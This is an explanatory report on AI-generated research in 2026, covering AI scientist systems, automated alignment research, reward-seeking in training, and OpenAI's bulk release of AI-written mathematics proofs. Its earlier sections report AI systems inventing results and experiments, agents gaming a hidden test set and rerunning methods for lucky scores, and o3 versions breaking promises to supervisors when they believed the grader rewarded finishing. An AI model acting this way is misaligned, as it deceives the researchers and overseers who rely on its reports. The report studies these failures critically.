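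The system's own ranking of its ideas is much weaker evidence. In a blind comparison of four systems on 11 research questions, experts gave Co-Scientist's proposals an average rank of 2.36, the best of the four but close to the 2.5 expected by chance. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake an experiment-ready idea for a discovery.

### Machine-learning papers and the code behind them

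In machine learning, the experiment is a computer program, so someone else can often repeat it in hours. Reviewers have looked at the code behind AI-written papers and found many that misreport what it did.

The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, forms hypotheses, runs computational experiments and writes papers about them. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent evaluation, found wrong or invented numbers in four of the seven manuscripts the system completed. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), five more experiments had failed to run, so only three of 12 attempts produced a paper without such errors. One of the system's papers described its algorithm as energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had gone up.

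*ScientistOne* (2026) reran code from a later version, AI Scientist v2, and from four other systems. The rerun reproduced the claimed result in five of 12 papers by AI Scientist v2, nine of 12 by AI-Researcher, and all 12 by ScientistOne, whose makers designed the test. In two of AI Scientist v2's seven failures, the rerun used different settings from the original, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that a number was invented.

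Some AI-written papers describe work that never took place. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) found one by AI Scientist v2 that described using two standard simulators of particle collisions, when the code had only fitted a simple formula to data it had generated itself. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that another system described extra experiments it had never run, although its developers had explicitly told it not to. The invented experiments tended to appear in secondary analyses, where a reviewer is less likely to notice them.

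This is hard to catch from the paper alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an audit that used equal numbers of sound and flawed studies, so guessing would be right half the time. Auditors who saw only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, while those who also had the research files were right 81.5%.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI coding agents wrote 117 computer science papers, none of which was good enough for a top conference. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. Scores fell sharply once reviewers could inspect the files. The manuscript didn't match the files in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex and 77% of those by Kimi Code, so one system's rate can't be applied to another.

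These error rates are uncertain. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), they come almost entirely from expert review or a single AI judge, and no known earlier study checked such verdicts claim by claim against blinded human labels.

Rerunning the code can't show whether an experiment was worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an AI agent worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the human researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agent's versions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1. One reviewer thought the agent had made its choices after the fact. The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewers may have been harsher because they had written competing papers and knew these were the agent's.

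That agent was built on Claude Opus 4.8, but many of the other figures are older. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found no later results for several tests that had been run once, on models from 2024 and 2025. Current systems may do considerably better.

### AI systems that do safety research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Developers hope to hand much of this research to AI, but a wrong result could lead them to release an unsafe model.

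Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a problem with a numerical score. The agents had to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the gap between the two models that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (trained model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

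If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would reach 80% with correct answers, a method that reaches 79.4% recovers 0.97 of the gap. Two of the researchers recovered 0.23 of the gap in seven days of tuning older methods. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents also found ways to cheat that Wen and colleagues had not predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they worked out the correct answers by changing their answer to one test question at a time and checking whether the score went up. They also tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. On programming questions, where they were supposed to rely on the weak model's judgments, they ran the programs to see which worked.

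The methods didn't always transfer to other tasks. The researchers tried two of them on mathematics and programming, and one worked on both while the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried one of the best methods on Anthropic's production system, it gained 0.5 points, within the noise. A high score on the original task was therefore weak evidence that a method would be useful elsewhere.

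Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used stricter controls in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents developed training methods against ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. For each kind, the agents could see their scores on three to five tests, but another test was hidden from them. Each agent also had to describe its method in a short paper that nobody could alter once the results came in.

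The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten behaviors. The researchers used that test to choose which methods to study further, so it was no longer an independent check on those methods. They therefore added an AI-run audit in which a simulated user tries to provoke bad behavior over several turns. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every case in this audit.

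The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 human researchers on all seven behaviors the humans worked on, but the comparison favored the agents. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If the scores of 150 equally good methods differed only by random error, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

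A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, as cheating. In most of the 39, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. The monitor and the agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed tricks that the model doesn't classify as cheating.

All of this depends on having a test for the behavior, and nobody can test a method against a failure that no one has thought of. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry most about judging whether a body of evidence means that a model is safe to deploy. Ten studies by copies of one AI system may all share a mistaken assumption, so they shouldn't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. In most sciences later work can correct such a mistake, but here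 the correction might come only after someone has deployed an unsafe model.

### Training that rewards persuasive output

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a person or program grades the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more common. If the grader overlooks certain errors, training does not discourage them and may reward the confident tone that helps them pass. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining errors will then be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to notice them.

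Suppose a grader rejects every report with an obvious error and approves everything else. The numbers here are invented and cover 100 reports before and after training.

| | Correct | Obvious error | Hidden error | Approved | Approved reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 83% |
| After | 60 | 5 | 35 | 95 | 63% |

The model has improved, since it now writes 60 correct reports instead of 50. But someone who relies on the grader's approval is worse off, because more than a third of the approved reports are wrong.

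A model might also learn to treat the grader's approval as a goal in itself. This is hard to detect, because a model that aims to please the grader acts the same as one that aims to help its users whenever the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing a model's beliefs. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each. One copy was trained on thousands of invented memos and articles in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other was taught that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished.

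Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Documents describing the grader's supposed wishes changed the early version's behavior by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on harmless programming style choices. The versions differed much less when the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

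This doesn't establish that o3, or any newer model, falsifies research. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and the models they tested had not gone through safety training. Trying to meet the grader's criteria also doesn't make every result suspect, because when Lean is the grader, a model meets them by writing a valid proof.

The risk is greater for a report on an experiment that the grader can't repeat. A model that has learned to seek approval might describe a failed experiment as a success if it expects the grader to prefer that. It might also report honestly whenever it thinks someone is checking, and a developer's tests would then overstate how honest it is the rest of the time.

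### Checks that don't depend on a convincing report

The easiest check is to rerun the code. Someone other than the author starts from the raw data in a clean environment and compares every number with the one in the paper. This catches invented results but not a bad choice of analysis, because the rerun repeats the same analysis.

Planting errors in research reports shows how well reviewers can find them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) took 50 claims from each of three AI systems' reports, including one by Kosmos, and tested whether AI auditors with access to the research files could find the corrupted claims. Eight machine-learning researchers also looked for errors in a corrupted paper, four of them with help from AI auditors. Eight people are too few to measure precisely how much the AI auditors helped. A developer could still use the same design with its own reviewers, but it should not tell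 them how many errors to expect.

Held-out data are data that the AI system never sees while it forms its hypothesis. They work best when used once. Wen and colleagues' agents repeatedly submitted answers to a hidden test set, which turned it into a practice set. Data from another laboratory also help, because a random half of one dataset will share any fault in the instrument that produced it.

Preregistration means writing down the prediction and the analysis before the data exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this fails when a language model is the measuring instrument, for example when it sorts thousands of speeches by tone. A researcher can run the model in private, find an analysis that gives the desired result, and then register it. The paper's remedy is to register the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. Laboratory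 predictions are harder to rig this way if nobody has already done the experiment.

Suppose an AI system claims that it can find approved drugs that slow a certain leukemia. Before any experiment, the developer files a dated document with an outside body that specifies the following:

- the 20 drugs that the system predicts will work, and 20 others drawn at random from the same catalogue
- one cell line and one dose
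- the definition of success for a drug, which is that it cuts cell growth by at least half
- the statistical test, Fisher's exact test, and a threshold of 5%

The laboratory receives 40 numbered vials and doesn't know which drugs the system chose. It finds that 12 of the 20 predicted drugs work and five of the 20 random ones do. If the 17 active drugs were spread at random over the two groups, 12 or more would be among the predicted ones 2.7% of the time, so the prediction passes. If 11 predicted drugs had worked instead of 12, the figure would have been 5.3% and the prediction would have failed.

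The narrow margin shows why the document has to fix the details in advance. If the laboratory had tried two doses on five cell lines, the developer could have chosen among ten results. If each result had an independent 5% chance of being a false success, the chance of at least one false success would be 40%.

The gain over random choice is 35 percentage points, but with so few drugs the true gain could be from about 4 to 58. Some of the 12 successes may also be inactive drugs. If the laboratory wrongly marks 10% of inactive drugs as active and misses no active ones, about one of the 12 is inactive. A second laboratory could retest those 12, mixed with inactive drugs and again without knowing which is which. If its errors are independent of the first laboratory's and equally rare, a drug that passed by mistake the first time has a 10% chance of passing again.

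## What publishing unverified results in bulk costs, and what withholding them costs

Experiments, audits and formal proofs take time, so a developer with several hundred unchecked results has to decide whether to publish them before they are checked. In October, OpenAI published its manuscripts first and left much of the checking for later. It could have kept them private until somebody had checked them. Both choices have drawbacks for people outside the company.

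### Who does the checking

Leech and colleagues estimate that the October results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each in computing. For the ten August results, Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but Scientific American gives $2,000 as the total. Willison also notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it spent that much on without finding a solution.

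Expert reading is slower and probably more expensive. In *Where will all the papers go?*, Craven (2026), a mathematician at the University of Birmingham, estimates that one person with an AI model could produce two minor papers a day in their own field. That would leave time to read both carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. At half a day per paper, one reader would need more than a year and a half of working days to read OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. At a week per paper, the reader would need about 16 years. A week is more realistic for long proofs in which subtle errors matter, and even that may be too little. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) notes that some long technical papers take years to review.

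Craven reports that the number of mathematics papers posted each month to arXiv, the main preprint server, rose 56%, from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August. These figures do not separate papers that AI wrote from papers whose human authors used AI to work faster. In *The End of Mathematics*, a talk at an OpenAI workshop, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) describes an especially steep rise in combinatorics and says it is unclear how much of the new work is interesting or correct. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reported in June that journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet.

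The number of referees has not grown to match. Editors usually ask people they know or people who have published in the area, and Craven expects them to avoid anyone who mass-produces papers with AI, so the extra requests go to the same experts as before. If submissions rise as fast as preprints have, an expert who used to review six papers a year would have to review nine. Craven adds that mathematicians referee other people's papers partly so that others will referee theirs, and refereeing a paper written by an AI model brings no such return.

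Bulk release need not burden referees, since OpenAI posted its manuscripts on GitHub instead of submitting them to journals. Craven sees little reason for AI output to go to journals at all, because a model does not need the credit. Most mathematicians can ignore the manuscripts, but someone who works on one of the 372 problems has to find out whether it is still open. That can be hard to do. Melissa Lee, who wrote the Information Age article, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on a favorite problem and found it so unintelligible that, at a journal, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

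Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its answer described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". That tells readers little unless they know how often the model wrongly flags correct results. OpenAI was better placed to run such checks, because it could have confirmed or dismissed each objection before anyone else had to read the paper.

### A theorem that rests on two others

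The October manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers claims that no algorithm can determine which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. One natural approach was to deduce this from the 1970 theorem about solutions in whole numbers.

The plan requires a way to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, using only statements of the form "this equation has a solution". With such a description, anyone could rewrite a question about whole-number solutions as a question about fractions. An algorithm for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, and no algorithm can do that. Nobody has found such a description, but Leech and colleagues explain that OpenAI's proof does not need one.

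The proof relies on two other new results from the same release:

- **A converse theorem for elliptic curves.** An elliptic curve can have finitely or infinitely many points whose coordinates are fractions, and no known method is guaranteed to determine which. A converse theorem starts from algebraic information about a curve, here at the prime 2, and draws a conclusion about a function attached to the curve. For many curves, older theorems then give the number of independent points.
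- **A modularity theorem, also at the prime 2.** Theorems of this kind show that certain algebraic objects come from modular forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry. The best-known example is the one that Andrew Wiles used to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

On October 10, Leech and colleagues described both results as unconfirmed, and neither appears to have been publicly confirmed since. They link to a copy of the first paper dated October 7, one day after the release, so OpenAI had apparently already revised it. A specialist who checked the argument in the original version would need to find out what had changed.

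The main proof depends on the two theorems being true, not on OpenAI's proofs of them being right. If the modularity proof had a gap, the result on Hilbert's tenth problem would be in doubt until somebody repaired the gap or proved the theorem another way.

The doubt grows as papers build on one another. Suppose each paper's own argument has a 95% chance of being right, errors are independent, and each new paper relies on two earlier ones, with no overlap.

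| Layer | Papers that must all be right | Chance that the theorem has a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on no unverified paper | 1 | 95% |
| Relies on two papers from the first layer | 3 | 86% |
| Relies on two papers from the second layer | 7 | 70% |
| Relies on two papers from the third layer | 15 | 46% |

Researchers can build on new results quickly. Leech and colleagues linked to a follow-up to the quasi-Riemann paper only four days after the release. Building on that paper was fairly safe because its main theorem had a Lean proof with a short statement, but more than half of the release had no such proof.

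Mathematicians can safely use unproved statements by stating them as assumptions. For more than a century they have published theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", so readers know what each one assumes. Authors could treat an unverified AI result the same way. But a manuscript presents its main claim as a theorem, so an author who cites it may not realize that the claim is still in doubt.

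### The credit dispute of August 2026

Lean had checked the main theorems of the ten results that OpenAI released in August, but a dispute over credit still followed. OpenAI originally said in its announcement that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American reported that specialists objected within days to the treatment of two of the ten.

One was the new bound on how densely spheres can fill a very high-dimensional space. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said the proof depends on an argument that Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented that argument as OpenAI's own. Miller called the company's conduct deliberate and systematic, and said it pointed to research misconduct.

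The other was the group that is not sofic. The key step in the argument combines ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology co-wrote. Thom called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the new paper. He objected to the announcement, because Thom's two papers showed that people had been making progress.

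OpenAI reworded the announcement. In October it also promised better citations in future releases. The rewording addresses Fournier-Facio's complaint but not Miller's, which was about the paper itself.

Miller's charge that the conduct was deliberate is harder to prove. A model can reproduce an argument from its training data without looking up the source, and the staff who edit the paper may not recognize the argument. That would be carelessness rather than theft, although Miller loses the credit either way. Fournier-Facio's account of the other paper also suggests that OpenAI's mathematicians were not trying to hide their sources.

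Specialists had ten results to examine in August and 372 families in October. Two of the ten results were disputed, and the same 20% rate would mean about 74 disputed families. But with a sample of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and the October papers may have better citations. Less famous results also have fewer readers who would recognize a borrowed argument.

### Students, careers and marketing

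Craven points out that doctoral students and postdocs need publications to get a job, but OpenAI doesn't need them. The company needs funding, and a press release helps more with that than a journal article does. It raised $122 billion in March 2026. If a model solves a student's thesis problem, the student may lose years of work toward a publication. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that experts expect graduate students to suffer most from the upheaval.

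Students also learn by working on problems, whether or not they solve them. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote down the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, and then the differences between neighbors, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6, or 3 × 2 × 1. Other powers follow a similar rule, and finding it on his own made later lessons on polynomials much easier for him to understand.

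Gowers was working on the case of cubes without knowing that Euler had settled it more than 200 years earlier. A published solution therefore needn't stop anyone from learning from a problem. But a student does lose the chance to be first, which matters a great deal for a career and probably for motivation too.

Litt expects the same incentives to change how mathematicians behave. As long as universities reward papers, the best career strategy may be "playing the slot machine for conjectures", or having an AI system pick problems and publishing whatever it solves. Some recent AI results finished a problem after other people had done deep work on it, so telling colleagues about a half-finished proof has become risky. Several of Litt's colleagues say they no longer want to discuss work in progress for this reason. This evidence is anecdotal, but the worry is rational for anyone who needs the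 credit.

Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that new and compelling "motivated explanations" should earn academic credit similar to what a proof of an open problem has traditionally earned. Litt, in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), thinks it unwise to reward exposition just because AI is still worse at it, since models improve faster than universities change their rules. Sanderson's reason is that understanding was always the purpose of mathematics. That would still apply if models became better at exposition, but a hiring committee would still have to work out which person or AI had written the explanation.

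Critics also see the releases as advertising. Michael Harris of Columbia University told the news agency AFP that the main AI companies were using mathematics to attract investment (*Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, The Star, 2026). Lee suggests that the October release could help OpenAI before its planned stock market listing, in which it reportedly hopes to be valued at up to $1.4 trillion.

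A commercial motive gives a company a reason to announce results early and to exaggerate them, as happened with the claim about a decade without progress, but it is not evidence that a theorem is false. But public mistakes also harm a company that sells reliability. Retraction Watch reported the three October withdrawals the day after they happened.

### Two declarations and their critics

Mathematicians have responded with two widely signed statements. The first, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), appeared on June 2. It came out of a conference of about 60 people at Leiden University, and a working group of 16 then spent eight months on the text. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the field's main international body, endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

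Alper and colleagues describe five threats: plausible but wrong proofs, lost attribution, distorted incentives, publicity before evaluation, and technology companies' growing influence over which questions mathematicians study. They recommend that authors disclose the tools they used, credit the sources of an AI result, and say so if they can't find them all. Only human authors should take credit and responsibility. Press releases and blog posts may accompany peer review but can't replace it. Alper and colleagues also ask companies that work with mathematicians to meet at least these standards.

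Ilka Agricola, who chairs the IMU's publishing committee, said AI can be a fantastic research assistant but called most of what was happening "a total mess where science itself is under attack", according to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*.

The second statement came soon after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. On September 11, Terence Tao posted *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Tao said they wrote it within a week and considered the matter too urgent for a longer consultation. By September 16, more than 7,200 people had signed it.

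The medalists argue that AI companies treat solved problems as a benchmark, whereas mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding that comes with it. When mathematicians solve a famous problem, others normally spend years discussing and simplifying the proof, until a student can read it in a textbook. Rushed announcements leave no time to write the proof up properly, isolate its new ideas or cite earlier work. Without mathematicians willing to develop them, the medalists write, ideas from AI "would never become fully alive". They also acknowledge that AI could accelerate real mathematical study. They call for urgent action from mathematicians, companies and society, but don't specify what anyone should do. The Leiden Declaration is more useful to a developer deciding how to publish its next result.

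Gowers agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it. Some mathematicians mainly want to understand and solve problems in order to do so. Others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means. Gowers thought the letter implied that this second attitude was wrong. (Gowers has contacts at OpenAI and receives free access to its best models, but has never taken payment from the company.)

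In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objects more sharply, arguing that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He sees a formally verified machine proof as one more tool, and argues that the effort of interpreting it may force mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding.

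The comparison works for the truth of a theorem but less well for understanding. Many people understood parts of the classification and could answer questions about them, while perhaps nobody yet understands the key steps of some AI proofs.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but thinks it is naive to complain that corporations have corporate goals. Doğan's stronger point is that universities and journals rewarded the number of papers for decades, and that the medalists missed a chance to push for a different system. The criticism is fair, because a company could follow every citation rule and still leave a student without a publishable thesis.

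### The case for publishing at once

Suppose a company finds a counterexample to a conjecture and keeps it secret. A doctoral student might then spend three years trying to prove the conjecture, and several other AI companies might pay to find the same counterexample.

Some duplication of this kind already happens. Litt describes three groups that proved Feige's 1/*e* conjecture, a statement about sums of random quantities, almost simultaneously and in very similar ways. Two of them said AI had found the proof. Litt also mentions that OpenAI reproduced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and Anthropic reproduced many of OpenAI's results. But those companies already knew a solution existed, so publication had not prevented the duplication, and the three proofs of Feige's conjecture are better evidence that secrecy leads to duplicated work.

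Withholding a solution may not keep the problem open for long. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt argues that the basic issue is the technology rather than the companies' behavior, since existing systems can already produce fairly good results for a few dollars. If so, there is little reason to ask one company to withhold its answers. A student working on a problem that a model can solve will probably be beaten to it anyway, and is better off finding out now than after another year of work.

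A company that withheld results would also know which conjectures were true while everyone else had to guess. It could use that knowledge in its own research, or hold back a proof until a competitor was about to announce the same theorem. The Leiden authors object to secrecy too, since they count it among the values of mathematics that nobody should need proprietary knowledge to follow a proof. Jim Portegies, who led their project, complains that technology companies keep key details private. After Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three competition problems, more than a year passed before a journal published the methods. (Results with security consequences raise separate questions.)

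Finally, withholding a paper prevents outsiders from checking it. OpenAI apparently kept the manuscript with the wrong sign for 18 days before releasing it, and it withdrew the manuscript within a day of publication. OSVerify found mistakes in eleven other preprints, which could be checked only because they were public. Outside readers also find simpler proofs and connections to earlier work, and the company may not know the people most likely to find them.

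How long a delay is worth depends on how often the results are wrong. Suppose everyone working on a problem stops as soon as a proof appears. If the proof is right, publishing it *d* months late costs each of them *d* months of unnecessary work. If it is wrong and the company publishes it at once, each of them loses the *t* months that pass before somebody finds the error. Suppose also that a check during the delay would catch every wrong proof. Delaying then saves time on average only if the share of wrong proofs is above

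*d* / (*d* + *t*)

The number of people working on the problem cancels out.

| Delay for checking | Time until somebody finds a public error | Delay saves time if more than this share is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 12 months | 14% |
| 2 months | 36 months | 5% |
| 24 months | 12 months | 67% |

Waiting two years for full peer review would therefore make sense only for a very unreliable batch. A two-month check is easier to justify, particularly for obscure problems, where an error may go unnoticed for years. The October record is not enough to decide whether either delay is justified, because the rate of fatal errors among the papers without Lean proofs could be below 1% or above 10%. The calculation leaves out the time people spend reading wrong proofs, which favors checking first, and the benefits of using a correct theorem early, which favor publishing sooner.

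### Harms that remain when every result is correct

Verification would keep researchers from spending weeks looking for a wrong sign or abandoning a problem because of a false proof. If Lean had checked the converse theorem, the modularity theorem and the argument that uses them, and the formal statements matched the original ones, the result on Hilbert's tenth problem would be safe to build on.

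Correct results also cause several of these harms. The August release is the best evidence, because there was a dispute over credit even though every main result had a Lean certificate. A student whose thesis problem is solved by a correct proof loses it for good, whereas a problem with a false proof is open again once somebody finds the error. Mathematicians also have more reason to keep unfinished work from their colleagues if models become better at finishing it. Even if every result were correct, journals would still receive more papers than they could handle, although referees could judge novelty and interest instead of checking correctness.

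In his talk, Litt describes an extreme version of this as a future to avoid, not a forecast. In his scenario, by 2028 AI systems formalize proofs cheaply and have repaired many errors in the existing literature. Mathematical progress still eventually stalls, because universities keep rewarding papers that hardly anyone reads, sometimes not even their authors.

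## Ways to release results in stages or after verification

On September 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its internal model had solved more than 100 open problems. The same day, nine mathematicians said they would advise the company on publishing the solutions. Their group, AGMAI, issued recommendations eight days later, and OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week after that.

### How AGMAI came about

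OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model's progress had surprised its own mathematicians, who then discussed how best to inform the field. OpenAI approached several outside mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with OpenAI to form an independent group, AGMAI, instead and invited others to join, according to the group's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The members include Gowers, Vakil and the physicist Edward Witten. AGMAI offers advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. Its members accept no payment for the work and have no power over companies' decisions.

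Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that OpenAI was responding to the Fields medalists' statement. The Institute for Advanced Study provides technical, legal and communications support. Members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. Hairer concedes that nine people can't represent the whole field, and that companies may ignore their advice or use it for publicity. But he argues that mathematicians could hardly complain about what companies publish if they refused to explain how to do better.

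In a comment under the post, Jerome Buzzi objected that a company with any interest in academic standards could have hired mathematicians to help it meet them. Those mathematicians could have helped with citation rules, which are well known, but they would have been less able to say what other mathematicians want from a release of hundreds of results, because nobody had faced one before.

AGMAI surveyed the mathematical community and received more than 600 replies. It reports that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people who answer surveys probably have stronger views than those who don't. The questions also concerned one case, in which OpenAI had announced many results without details.

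### Two routes to publication

AGMAI opens *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other researchers can't use. The rest of the document is for companies that still do such testing.

If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI wants the traditional route: post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. The second route is for results that the people who prompted the AI system don't understand. The company should then do the following:

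1. **Search the literature.** The company looks for earlier work related to the ideas in each proof and cites it, even if the model found the ideas independently.
2. **Rewrite the proof.** A model turns its first version into a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction, precise statements and standard terms. AGMAI accepts that models may fall short of human standards here, but still expects companies to do the best they can.
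3. **Use an independent repository.** No AI company should control it. Each paper needs a permanent identifier that others can cite and a record of later changes, and ideally a place for comments.
4. **Disclose how the model worked.** For each result, the company publishes the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. AGMAI also encourages companies to publish the model's original output, before anyone cleaned it up.
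5. **Formalize as much as possible.** Where this would take too long, the company states clearly what software has checked. A proof might be formal except for some standard theorems that it takes from the literature, for example.
6. **Account for the failures.** The company documents how it came to use AI on each problem. For a large release, it also explains how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the models failed to solve.
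7. **Pay for human understanding.** The more important and complex the results, the more support the company owes. Existing nonprofit institutions decide who receives the money, so neither the company nor AGMAI does. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, mentions grants and conferences as examples.

AGMAI doesn't require anyone to verify a proof before publication. It calls for significant results to be released "as soon as possible", in a form that shows readers what hasn't been checked. A company could follow all seven steps and still publish a false theorem if it accurately labeled what hadn't been checked. The literature search is the step most likely to prevent disputes like the one in August. OpenAI told Scientific American at the time that it was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians".

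### OpenAI's October release, point by point

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Tried about 4,000 problems on one and defended the practice | No |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published 15 days after announcing the first 100 | Largely |
| Find and cite related work | Promised better citations in future releases | Partly |
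| Rewrite proofs as conventional papers | Promised better exposition in future releases | Partly |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with earlier versions, a log of changes and a citation block for each paper | Partly |
| Name the model and publish prompts, reasoning, time and cost for each result | Left the model unnamed, summarized its reasoning for ten results and gave an average for computing | Mostly not |
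| Formalize proofs or state their status | Formalized 42% by October 7 and warned that other results could have issues | Partly |
| Document the choice of problems and the failures | Gave the total number of attempts, but no list of the failures | Partly |
| Let outside nonprofits distribute funding | Promised workshops, conferences and special programs, without saying who would choose them | Unclear |
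| Don't treat releases as marketing | Used the announcement to say that it was working to release the model | Disputed |

OpenAI's announcement mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning but no prompts, while Leech and colleagues report that the same ten results came with prompts. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI maths release* that a person edited the quasi-Riemann paper for readability, and that a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of abelian varieties was another exception to OpenAI's standard procedure.

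OpenAI had only a week to improve 722 manuscripts, but it had set the date itself. Several of the gaps would also have been easy to fill. The company presumably had the prompt and running time for each result and could have published them in a spreadsheet.

OpenAI defends continued testing by saying it helps the company develop better tools for scientists, and OpenAI does need to know what its models can do. But the private round suggested earlier, in the style of First Proof, would measure this without taking an open problem from anyone. Its main drawback for OpenAI is that it wouldn't produce a famous solution to announce.

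Constantin reports that AGMAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" and warned that proprietary models could create a "two-tier system" in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else. According to Capucci (2026), a mathematician who welcomed AGMAI's September document, one of its points is that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to powerful models.

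The Association for Human Mathematics was harsher. The day after the release, AHM (2026) accused OpenAI of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The accusation is overstated, because although OpenAI rejected AGMAI's first request, it partly followed at least five of the others. A boycott would also remove the people best placed to press OpenAI to meet the remaining requests.

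### What each alternative protects against

AGMAI's steps mostly concern what a company publishes alongside a result. A company also has to decide how much to check the result before releasing it, and it can combine several methods.

| Method | Protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof before publication | False theorems, if the formal statement is right | Computing, and long delays in fields that Mathlib covers poorly |
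| Confidential expert review | Errors, missing citations and results of no interest | Scarce experts, who can't consult colleagues |
| Status labels with public correction | Readers who mistake a claim for a checked theorem | Readers find the errors after publication |
| Small batches | Overloaded reviewers and repeated mistakes | The last results may wait for years |
| Dated commitment | Losing credit during a delay | Nobody else can check or use the proof |
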